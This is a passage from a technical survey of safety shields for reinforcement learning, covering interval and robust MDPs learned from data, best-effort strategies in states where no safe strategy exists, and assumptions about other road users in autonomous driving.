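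Size is another limit. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit lists every state individually, so it can handle only small models, and the largest task in Heck and colleagues' comparison has 87,000 states. The researchers in these tests also knew how the simulator worked and could give the shield the right probabilities, whereas a real shield has to rely on estimates. A designer also can't assume that an agent trained with a shield will learn to act safely without it. When Könighofer and colleagues trained agents with shields to play a two-player version of Snake and then removed the shields, most of them behaved less safely than agents that had never had one.

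## Can a shield learn how its environment behaves?

A probabilistic shield needs the probability of every outcome, but estimates from records can be wrong. Suppose a drone met two gusts in 100 trials, although the true rate is 5%. A shield that used the recorded 2% would calculate the risk of flying north from 3B as 0.04% instead of 0.25%. The safety game avoids this error by ignoring probabilities. An intermediate approach models the environment as an opponent who chooses the probabilities, but only from a set that the data support.

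### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. After the agent acts, an adversary picks probabilities that respect the bounds and add up to one, and chance then picks the outcome. A robust MDP is the more general form, in which the adversary picks from any set 𝒫(s, a) of probability distributions. The worst-case risk x(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state, if the agent acts as safely as possible, is 1 in an unsafe state. In all other states, it is the smallest solution of

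x(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · x(s′)

If every interval runs from 0 to 1, the adversary can make any listed outcome certain, and the model is the safety game again. If the bounds of every interval are equal, the model is an ordinary MDP. Collecting data moves the model from the safety game towards the MDP.

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard formula for the width of the intervals, and *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses it as one of its two methods. After n independent trials, the true probability lies within √(ln(2/γ) / (2n)) of the observed frequency with probability at least 1 − γ.

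Take a drone that flies east from 2B. A gust carries it to 3C, where it is safe. Without a gust it reaches 3B, and from there its best move is north, which ends in a crash only if gusts strike in both 3B and 4C. The adversary therefore wants calm air in 2B and gusts in the other two cells. If the interval for a gust runs from l to u in each cell, the worst-case risk is (1 − l) × u². Suppose that 5% of the trials in each cell had a gust, and let γ be 1%:

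| Trials in each cell | Interval for a gust | Worst-case risk of flying east from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 21.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 10.1% | 1.03% |
| 10,000 | 3.4% to 6.6% | 0.42% |
| 100,000 | 4.5% to 5.5% | 0.29% |
| Rate known exactly | 5% | 0.24% |

A shield with a 1% threshold would forbid this move until it had about 1,060 trials from each cell, although the move was acceptable all along.

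Each interval has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, so if all of them must hold at once, the designer has to divide the permitted error among them. The drone has 64 possible moves and outcomes beside the building, and covering all 64 with a total error of 1% makes the intervals only about a third wider, because γ enters the formula through a logarithm.

The adversary in this example makes the air calm in one cell and gusty in the next, although the real wind is probably similar in both. It can do this because the model lets it choose from each interval separately. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues accept this source of conservatism for speed in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), since finding the best policy is NP-hard in general when the choices in different states depend on each other.

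For goals, the lower bound matters most. Any fixed positive chance of clear air lets the mine's pump run eventually, but if the lower bound is zero, the adversary can keep the methane there forever. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls a model stable if every transition that can occur has a lower bound above zero, and proves that the standard tools for MDPs work for stable models, while unstable models need the more demanding tools for games.

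### A guarantee with a confidence level

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield before training starts. They sample a simulator in every state with every action, turn the counts into intervals and compute a shield for the resulting robust MDP. The shield carries a risk budget from state to state, like the one Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall had introduced for known MDPs in 2025. The difference is that the current budget b must now cover the next budgets b′(s′) under the worst probabilities in the set:

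max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · b′(s′) ≤ b

The intervals contain all the true probabilities with a confidence the designer chooses, which was 95% in the experiments. If they do, the theorem guarantees that every policy the shield permits keeps the total risk within the limit, during training and afterwards. If the sample was misleading and the intervals miss a true probability, the guarantee does not apply.

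The paper also calls the shield minimally restrictive, because it allows every policy that is safe for the whole robust MDP, up to a small numerical error. Like the worst-case shield, it is minimally restrictive only relative to the model. It may still block a policy that is safe in the real environment but unsafe under some other probabilities in the set, and with 100 trials per cell there are many such policies. The theorem guarantees near-optimal reward in the real environment only as the intervals shrink.

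Both results require that the abstraction merge only states with the same outcome probabilities, and that some policy stay within the risk limit even in the worst case. Without such a policy, there is no shield. The proof of optimality also requires that the sequence of abstract states and actions reveal exactly which real states the agent passed through.

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) presents an earlier interval shield for systems with continuous states, including a simulated spacecraft. Its intervals allow for learning errors, noise and the coarseness of the grid, but the designer must supply limits on the noise and on how irregular the unknown motion can be. Reed and Lahijanian explain that unlimited noise would eventually push the system out of any bounded region.

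*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) describes its shield as maximally permissive, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call it overly conservative. Both descriptions can be right, because the shield fixes a set of allowed actions for each state and looks for the largest such sets that are safe under all admissible probabilities. In the chain of four decisions where the agent may choose the risky action B only once, the designer of a shield with fixed sets has to pick beforehand the one state where B is allowed. With a budget, the agent can decide along the way where to use B. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not run the earlier shield in their experiments, so nobody has measured how much reward this freedom adds.

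One study compared its interval shield with a shield built from the true probabilities and another that treated observed frequencies as exact. The six tasks included two versions of PAC-MAN, and the number of samples per state and action ranged from 10 to 20,000. The interval shields met the safety requirement wherever there was enough data to build them, and with large samples their rewards came close to those of the shield built from the true probabilities. The frequency-based shield earned high rewards early but often broke the requirement with small and medium samples. In a slippery version of PAC-MAN, small samples left the intervals so wide that no interval shield could be built.

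These tests were not very strict. Four of the six tasks tolerated a failure rate of 50%, and each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes would complete 15 without failing almost half the time, so the test could hardly confirm the 99% safety that one task demanded. Building the shield also requires trying every action in every state beforehand, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be feasible with a real drone. *DARSY* (2026), a tool that computes a single policy with a certified minimum chance of success, also starts from simulator data.

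### Learning from a fixed record

Where no simulator exists, there may still be recorded runs to learn from. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from a fixed set of runs produced by an older policy. A program then searches for a better policy among the actions the shield allows, and falls back on a shielded version of the old policy where there is little data.

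Their theorem states that, at a chosen confidence level (90% in the experiments), every action the shield allows is safe enough in the real environment. The theorem assumes that the designer knows which transitions exist and that each state has at least one sufficiently safe action. The shield also evaluates each action separately, as simpler probabilistic shields do, so small risks can still add up.

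Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shield helped most when there was little data. On the largest benchmark, a maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the average unshielded run, for every size of record. On a frozen lake with holes, small records led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

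In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the old policy got worse as the dataset grew. The intervals narrowed while the threshold stayed the same, so the shield allowed actions it had previously blocked. Part of the earlier safety had come from the wider intervals, so a threshold tuned on a small dataset may be too permissive once there is more data.

### Learning while the shield is on

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has neither a simulator that can start in any state nor a logbook. The designer supplies the list of possible outcomes, and the agent gathers the frequencies itself:

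1. The program computes a first shield without any data.
2. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes. It normally takes the best action the shield allows, but in 5% of steps it picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones.
3. The program re-estimates the probabilities from all the outcomes so far, computes a new shield and returns to step 2.

The agents take some random steps because a cautious shield can block the data that would relax it. The shield cannot distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions that nobody has tried. When the researchers limited random exploration to actions the shield allowed, agents in two of the five environments failed to find better routes. The shield guarantees nothing during the random steps, which make up about five of the 100 steps in an episode.

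The researchers compared three estimators:

| Estimator | Output | Guarantee with limited data | Weakness in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | one smoothed probability | none | the agent hardly left the start in one environment |
| PAC | Hoeffding interval | contains the truth with a chosen confidence | sometimes stayed too wide to certify any action |
| LUI | interval that starts from a prior guess and moves with the data | none | pinned the agent to a familiar route in one environment |

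The smoothing in MAP can be strong. With the paper's settings and two possible outcomes, an accident that has not happened in 100 trials still gets an estimated probability of 7.6%, which is above the shield's 5% threshold.

A shield can also use either end of a risk interval. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. Robust shields were not always safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often, which narrowed the route's risk intervals and made it look safe. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although there may have been a safer one through states the agent had rarely visited.

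With the default settings (LUI, read robustly), the results depended heavily on the environment. In a task with a choice between two roads, the unshielded agent took the lucrative one and failed in 40% of episodes, while the shielded agent never failed and earned about half as much. In a task near a gravity well, the unshielded agent crashed in 99% of episodes, with a reward of 30. A shield with the true probabilities lowered the crash rate to 4.5%, with a reward of 20. The learned shield was about as safe, at 3.9%, but its remaining uncertainty about the probabilities reduced the agent's reward to 8.

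Updating the shield more often did not solve this. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the reward near the gravity well fell below zero.

### Learning the list of outcomes

Except for one version of the June shield and the method for continuous systems, all these methods take the list of possible outcomes as given. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, had already tried to learn the list. Their program builds a finite automaton from the agent's experience and merges situations that have behaved alike, so that it can use a crash in one place to warn the agent in a similar one. It treats actions the agent hasn't tried as safe, because otherwise the first shield would block almost everything.

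The safety proof applies once the learned automaton permits everything the real system can do. Waga and colleagues argue that training reaches this point in the limit, if the agent eventually explores all available actions and the episodes are long enough. The program can't detect at any finite time that it has reached this point. Until then, the shield reduces accidents but isn't guaranteed to prevent them all. In a car-racing task, it cut the episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77%, but in a grid world with a second robot, it cut bad episodes by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

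In a newer method, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the chance that a whole manoeuvre will end safely, without modelling the environment's transitions. They report considerably safer training, but their shield relies on the network's estimate, whereas the interval methods use a bound.

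### Outcomes nobody has seen

An event that never occurred in n trials may still be possible. If its true probability is r, then n clean trials in a row happen with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, one needs enough trials to bring this down to 5%, which takes about 3/r:

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
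| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

These numbers apply to one action in one state. Pooling trials from several cells saves time but assumes that the cells behave alike.

No number of trials brings the bound to zero, so data cannot help a shield that tolerates no risk. It must keep a northwest gust in its model even if one has never blown, and it must forbid every cell that such a gust would endanger. A shield that tolerates some risk can benefit from data if the mission is short. If the northwest gust occurs at most once in 1,000 moves, it adds only about 0.01% to the risk of flying north from 3C.

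Long missions require much more testing. Suppose a boiler has to run for a year, and a surge that no valve setting can counter has a fixed chance of occurring each second. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of a surge during the year is at most 1% takes about 300 years of operation without one. At the same confidence level, testing for a mission of any length has to last about 3/ε times as long as the mission, where ε is the tolerated risk.

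The alternative is to delete the unseen outcome, but data alone can never justify that, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note. For environments whose possible outcomes are unknown, they also assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, 299 trials without an outcome are enough to delete it with 95% confidence. But if northwest gusts actually occur once in 1,000 moves, there is a 74% chance that 299 trials contain none and the program deletes a real danger.

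Learning can thus replace assumptions about how often events occur, but the designer must still assume which events are possible, whether by listing them or by stating a minimum probability or a limit on noise.

### When the data stop applying

The confidence formulas hold only if future trials resemble past ones, and the agent can break this condition by changing its own behaviour. Suppose the water tank's valve is closed and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, with all amounts equally likely. The probability that the level drops below 4 litres within a second is 10% from 4.9 litres and 90% from 4.1 litres, but a model with one-litre bands records both levels as the same state. If the old policy usually closed the valve near the top of the band, the recorded frequency of such drops will be close to 10%. Under a new policy that closes it near the bottom, the true probability is close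 to 90%, although the household has not changed. More data from the old policy would only narrow the shield's estimate around 10%.

This is why the June theorem requires merged states to have the same outcome probabilities. The designer could also widen the interval to cover every level in the band, but the interval would then run from 0 to 100%, and the shield would again have to guard against the opponent of the safety game.

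The environment can change too. Suppose the drone has recorded 10,000 trials per cell, with gusts in 5% of them, and then the weather changes so that gusts occur in 30% of moves. After 100 more trials per cell, the pooled frequency has risen only to 5.2%. The shield calculates a worst-case risk of 0.45% for flying east from 2B, while the true risk is 6.3%.

Suilen and colleagues designed the LUI estimator partly for this situation. Its intervals have no guarantee, but they can widen again when new data contradict them, and a variant keeps adapting if the probabilities change. They point out that Hoeffding intervals can't be modified in this way, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution.

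Discarding old data also has a drawback. A shield that used only the latest 500 trials from each cell would adapt much faster to the windy weather. But in normal weather, its worst-case estimate for flying east from 2B would stay at about 1.5%, so with a 1% threshold the shield would almost never allow the move.

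## What should an agent do in states where no strategy is safe?

An agent may be outside the winning region because it started there, because a surprise such as a northwest gust pushed it there, or because the region is empty, as it is for the water tank with heavy use. The opponent in the safety game can then force an accident whatever the agent does, so the game gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

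The usual definition of a shield also leaves its behavior unspecified in states where no strategy is safe. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines a shield as a strategy whose outcomes are all safe if the agent starts in a winning state, so a program that allows every action in the other states still meets the definition. The toolkit by Pranger and Könighofer falls back on the least risky action, but this wouldn't help against an opponent, because every action in these states would then have a risk of 100%.

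Yet the actions can differ a great deal. In cell 4A of the drone grid, flying east always ends in the building, while flying north ends there only if a gust comes at the wrong moment. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, argues that an agent should keep trying in such states, because the real environment may be random or even helpful, and because the model may give the opponent moves that the real environment doesn't have. Bloem and colleagues adopted this goal and call it "never give up".

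### Dominance

For a fixed starting state, Faella compares an agent's strategies by the set of environment strategies against which each one stays safe. Let S(σ) be this set for a strategy σ. A strategy σ dominates another strategy τ if S(σ) contains all of S(τ) and at least one more environment strategy. An agent that follows τ could then switch to σ and still be safe against every environment strategy in S(τ).

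| Strategy σ | Condition | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | S(σ) contains every environment strategy | no |
| Dominant | S(σ) contains S(τ) for every strategy τ | no |
| Best-effort, also called admissible | no strategy dominates σ | yes |

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If a winning strategy exists, all best-effort strategies are winning, and if a dominant one exists, they are all dominant. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) lists these relations. When a winning strategy exists, an agent therefore gives up nothing by following a best-effort one.

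Bloem and colleagues treat "admissible" and "dominant" as synonyms, but *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) points out that dominance is strictly stronger. Cell 3B of the drone grid shows the difference. One possible wind gusts at every step if the drone starts by flying north and never gusts if it starts by flying east. Another does the reverse. North fails against the first wind and east fails against the second, so neither choice is dominant, but both can be part of a best-effort strategy.

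### Winning, pending and lost

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, sort the situations an agent can reach into three classes. A situation is winning if the agent can enforce its goal from there, losing if it cannot achieve the goal even with the environment's help, and pending otherwise. A strategy is best-effort exactly when, in every situation it can lead to, it enforces the goal if the situation is winning and can still succeed under some behavior of the environment if the situation is pending. In a losing situation it may do anything.

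A best-effort strategy always exists. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) prove this in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*. They start with any strategy, look for a situation in which it does worse than it could, and replace the strategy from that point on. Repeating this leads in the limit to a strategy with no such situations left. Their example is a robot that builds an arch out of blocks next to a person who can always take it apart. Ordinary synthesis returns "unrealizable" for this problem, but a robot following a best-effort strategy keeps building and finishes the arch if the person lets it.

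Aminof and colleagues prove that, for goals in linear temporal logic, finding such a strategy is also no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. Faella had already given a simple procedure for games without assumptions, which computes a winning strategy for the winning states, keeps it fixed there, and then computes a cooperative strategy for the remaining states. Faella notes that this procedure also works for safety goals.

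### A best-effort shield

Nobody seems to have written this rule down as a shield, but it follows directly. Let W be the winning region and C the cooperative region, from which the agent can stay safe if the environment helps.

- In W, allow the same actions as the worst-case shield.
- In C but outside W, allow action a in state s if Post(s, a) contains at least one state in C.
- Outside C, allow everything, because an accident is certain.

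This shield permits exactly the best-effort strategies. Breaking the first rule lets the environment force an accident that the agent could have ruled out, and breaking the second makes an accident certain when it was still avoidable. An agent that follows both rules never leaves W once inside it, and from the rest of C the environment can keep the agent safe by choosing the right outcome each time.

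On the drone grid, all 16 cells beside the building belong to C. In the six lost cells, the best-effort shield blocks only three actions, which are flying east from 4A, 4B and 4C. The shield based on the helpful wind blocks the same three, but it allows flying east from 4D, which the best-effort shield blocks because flying north is safe there.

The rule would also have been useful after an assumption about the environment failed. If an unexpected northwest gust blows the drone from 3C to 4B, the shield can still stop it from flying straight into the building.

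### The tank with heavy use

The best-effort shield does not help in the water tank, because it blocks no actions. The household can draw up to 1.5 litres per second, so W is empty. With the valve open, inflow and outflow may both be 1 litre per second, and with the valve closed, outflow may be zero. In both cases the level can stay constant forever, so every action at every level from 1 to 99 litres leaves the agent a chance of staying safe.

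It even lets the agent close the valve with 3 litres left. No strategy that opens the valve dominates this choice, although it looks foolish. The household might draw nothing as long as the valve is closed, but 1.5 litres per second if the agent opens it, while the inflow stays at 1. Closing the valve is then safe forever, and opening it empties the tank. Faella's general proof works the same way. Wherever two strategies choose different actions in a pending situation, one can construct an environment in which the first succeeds and the second fails.

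The shield would block more actions if the model ruled out such a helpful household. If the household always drew at least half a litre per second, closing the valve for three seconds would lower the level by at least 1.5 litres, so the shield would forbid closing it below 2.5 litres. This limit depends on the smallest possible outflow, whereas a worst-case shield's lower limit depends on the largest.

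### If the outflow doesn't depend on the valve

People in the shower usually don't know whether the valve is open. We can account for this uncertainty by comparing strategies on the same fixed sequence of flows. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022) use this comparison, called remorse-free dominance, in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*. A dominant strategy may fail only on sequences where every other strategy would also have failed, so the agent never has reason to regret its choice.

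Suppose the tank holds 3 litres and the agent has to stay safe for the next 48 seconds. The level can rise by at most 96 litres in that time, so it can't exceed 99, and more water is always better. For any fixed sequence of flows, keeping the valve open gives at least as high a level at every moment as any other strategy, so it is dominant. Closing the valve is strictly worse, because with 1 litre per second flowing out, the tank would run dry within three seconds, whereas an open valve would keep the level steady. A shield based on this comparison would forbid closing the valve.

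Over an unlimited period, extra water can become a danger, and no dominant strategy exists. Suppose the tank contains 95 litres, the valve is closed but free to change, and the agent must decide whether to open it without knowing the future flows. If the inflow is about to be 2 litres per second with no outflow, opening the valve makes the tank overflow within three seconds. If instead the household is about to draw 1.5 litres per second for 188 seconds and then stop, with an inflow of 1 litre per second, opening the valve at once leaves exactly 1 litre, while waiting even one second leaves the tank empty.

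The drone fares better if the gusts don't depend on its moves. Always flying north then keeps it at least as far north and at least as far west as any other strategy would on the same sequence of gusts. If the drone still hits the building, every other strategy would have hit it too, so always flying north is dominant. This breaks the tie between north and east in 3B without any need to measure how often gusts occur.

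Brenguier also proves that the input sequences on which such a strategy succeeds form an optimal input assumption. For a drone that starts in 2A, always flying north fails only if the first three moves all meet a gust, so the resulting assumption is that at least one of them does not. This assumption is close to what a drone owner would have assumed, and the method of deleting moves could not find it.

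Remorse-free dominance is harder to compute, since a program has to compare different strategies on the same inputs and can't determine the answer from W and C alone. Its advantage for safety goals is that dominant strategies for separate processes combine into a dominant strategy for the whole system. Finkbeiner and Passing show that this doesn't hold for liveness goals. If two processes must each eventually send a message, waiting for the other to send first can be a dominant strategy for each, but if both wait, neither message is ever sent.

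### Adding an assumption without inviting tricks

Assuming that the flows don't depend on the valve rules out the household that rewards a closed valve. Other assumptions can break ties too, but the designer has to add them in the right way. To show what can go wrong, Aminof and colleagues use the example of the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, a captive who has to load boxes until rescued. C-3PO assumes that the captors will dismantle any droid that stops loading while boxes remain. Under this assumption, C-3PO is certain to be dismantled if it loads nothing in the first step.

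If the goal is the implication "assumption → survival", however, a best-effort strategy can include loading nothing. An environment might spare an idle droid but dismantle a working one. Sparing the idle droid breaks the assumption, which makes the implication true. The solution is to compare strategies only against environments that satisfy the assumption. For a shield with a safety assumption, this means deleting the moves the assumption excludes before computing W and C.

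### Choosing among the permitted actions

The best-effort rule needs no stated assumption, but it gives no guarantee outside the winning region and ignores how likely each outcome is. In cell 3A, the drone's risk of crashing is 0.73% if it flies north and 14% if it flies east, but the best-effort shield allows both. Dominance leaves many strategies tied, which Faella sees as an advantage because the agent can then pursue a second goal. For a learning agent, that goal is reward. A water heater rewarded for keeping the level low might repeatedly close the valve at 3 litres.

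Faella suggests combining the two approaches, so that the agent follows a winning strategy where one exists and maximizes its probability of success elsewhere. Probabilities shouldn't replace the game altogether, because a strategy that succeeds with probability one may still fail on some path, even when another strategy is certain to succeed. For the tank, the probability calculation also needs a time limit, because the winning region is empty.

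Without probabilities, a shield could choose the action that delays the accident longest in the worst case. With 3 litres left, opening the valve keeps the tank above its limit for at least four seconds, while closing it does so for little more than one second. But this rule works poorly on its own in 4A, where one direction always leads to a crash in the next step and the other can. The shield would have to use delay only to break ties among the actions that the best-effort rule allows.

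However, the theory changes for games whose outcomes are ranked by a number. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) shows that in these games, undominated strategies can be overly optimistic and a winning strategy can be dominated. The paper therefore looks for strategies that are both winning and undominated.

A designer can also rank the requirements. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) start with an easy goal and add further demands one by one. Their strategies enforce as many of these goals as possible and keep as many of the others as possible achievable. The agent can't prevent the heavily used tank from running dry, but it can prevent an overflow. With "never overflow" as the first goal, a shield would again forbid opening the valve above 93 litres, which the plain best-effort shield allows.

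If a person is available, the agent can call for help. Bloem and colleagues describe a controller that tracks whether the environment is following a counterstrategy and alerts a human operator at least a given number of steps before a possible failure. An owner who needs a minute to reach the tank would want the alarm at 31 litres, but only while the household is using water faster than it flows in.

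### Shields that come close

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes the closest published shield with this name, but that shield instead corrects the commands that a human operator and a planning program send to a drone. One rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two steps. If the planner commands it to stay longer, the shield sends it elsewhere, and from then on the drone's real position may differ from the one the planner's commands are based on. An older type of shield had to end such deviations within a fixed number of steps, which was impossible here because the planner's next commands could prolong them forever.

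When it can, the admissible shield guarantees a quick return to the planner's route. Otherwise it chooses a correction that ends the deviation as soon as possible if the operator and planner happen to cooperate, for instance by ordering the drone to wait where they think it is. Best-effort play determines only how the shield hands back control. The safety rules still come from a worst-case game, and no shield exists if the agent can't win that game.

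No published shield for a learning agent appears to use dominance to decide which actions are safe enough in lost states. The probabilistic shield that Jansen and colleagues defined in 2018 has the most similar effect, because it compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. With a factor δ of one half, it would forbid flying east from 3A, which the best-effort rule permits. With a δ of one tenth, it would let the drone in 4A fly straight into the building, because the safest alternative carries a 14% risk.

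## What should a shield assume about people and other agents?

A car following another must leave enough room to stop when the car ahead brakes. A shield can calculate this distance only if it assumes something about how hard the car ahead will brake.

### The distance to the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a formula for the distance. It belongs to a set of driving rules that they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Suppose the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed w. During its response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at a rate of up to a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The smallest safe gap is then

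d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if this number is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

Take two cars that both drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds within one second, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 20 + 1 + 22²/8 = 81.5 metres to stop. The required gap depends on what it assumes about the car ahead:

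| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Its stopping distance | Required gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can stop instantly | 0 m | 81.5 m | 830 |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 31.5 m | 1,970 |

We calculated the last column for cars that are five metres long and keep exactly the required gap. In the first row, the rear car treats every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would make normal traffic flow impossible.

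The other rows depend on an assumption that may be false. If the rear car keeps a gap of 31.5 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the rear car can hit it at about 14 m/s. Responding faster is a safer way to shorten the gap than relying on that assumption. A robot that responds in 0.2 seconds needs a gap of only 31.1 metres, even if it allows for braking at 8 m/s².

The formula also requires B to be at least as large as b. If the rear car assumed that the car ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s², the formula would give a gap of zero, even though the cars would come six metres closer before their speeds matched.

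Under RSS, when the gap becomes too small, the rear car has its response time to react and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may start again only when the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead. If the gap starts out safe, it must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and the formula leaves enough room for the response from that moment on. The response ends with a safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove that the rule for driving in one direction is both safe and optimal.

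### When no distance is enough

A car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot stop them from driving into it. If the other cars are modelled as fully hostile players in a game, it has no safe strategy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot.

The same problem arises when two cars drive towards each other. If one never brakes, the other can stop in time and still be hit. RSS therefore assumes that both cars brake, with the one driving against the direction of its lane braking harder. If both drive at 20 metres per second, with the response and braking from the example above, they need 163 metres between them. This assumption requires the other driver to help avoid a collision, as well as limiting how badly they behave.

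RSS therefore has a weaker goal than a worst-case shield. The car must never cause an accident, but it may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take this standard from the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care towards others. They also prove that no accidents happen if all road users follow the rules and stay within the assumed limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents such rules in assume-guarantee form.

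The alternative is to accept some risk. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this for drones, which may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly.

### Who sets the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers, because each number determines what a driver may assume about others. Standard 2846 from IEEE, an engineers' association, partly meets this need. It lists driving situations and states which properties of other road users a safety model must put a limit on. In its overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

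When one car follows another, the standard requires an assumed limit on how hard the road user ahead brakes, but the overview gives only a symbol for it. IEEE found only two precedents in regulation. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the gap of 61.5 metres in the table. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping classifies the car's own braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

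How cautious a shield is around pedestrians depends heavily on the maximum speed it assumes for them. The overview lists speeds measured in earlier research, including a maximum of 4.6 metres per second in one study of people crossing at intersections and 12.4 in another entry. At the lower speed, someone ten metres from the lane would reach it in 2.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 30 metres. At the higher speed, they would reach it in 0.8 seconds, and the car would cover 11 metres. A shield that assumed the higher speed would have to slow the car for almost everybody on the pavement.

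Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical limits from driving data. Such data can't rule out that the next driver will brake harder, and people also respond to the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a new driving program might occasionally confuse other drivers by doing something odd, and a simulator that was accurate for the old program may not show this.

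IEEE's working group says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard also does not cover errors in perception and prediction. The group has since published a guide to choosing and validating the values.

### Assuming that others obey the law

A shield can also take its assumptions from traffic law. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define legal safety as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* explains that the prediction leaves out illegal behaviour because allowing for everything physically possible could block unnecessarily large parts of the road.

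Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how such a safety layer works:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a route based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. A second program calculates every place that the others could legally reach in the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed route at which the car can still avoid all these places, and plans an emergency manoeuvre from there, for example to a standstill in a permitted area.
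4. The car follows the proposed route only up to that moment. By then the program must have verified a new plan, or the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre.

The proposed route doesn't have to be safe from beginning to end. A route past a parked van may conflict with something a cyclist could do in four seconds, but the car can start on it if it can still stop after two seconds. By then the cyclist has usually done something harmless, and the program can verify the next part. A worst-case shield can likewise allow an action because a safe continuation exists.

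Pek and colleagues tested their method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even when the planner that proposed its routes ignored all other road users. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, the program looks three to six seconds ahead. Althoff reports that the safety layer did not make the car drive any worse. The researchers used data from test drives in Munich for their simulation, so a city where drivers routinely ignore lanes and signals would be a harder test.

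### Hostile for safety, predictable for comfort

A shield can also treat people as opponents and leave predictions to the program that chooses among the safe actions. *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) does this for a car that follows another. According to the description that comes with UPPAAL, the software that solves the game, the rear car chooses once per second whether to accelerate, keep its speed or brake. The front car then chooses from the same three options and may try to make the rear car lose. The rear car loses if the distance between them ever falls to 5 or less.

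If the rear car acted at random, it crashed within 100 seconds in about 85% of simulated runs. The solver found a strategy that prevents every crash and usually leaves the car more than one safe action. This strategy still lets the car stay parked or drive backwards, so a learning program picked the safe actions that kept the cars closest together. The average distance between them fell from 138 to 24.

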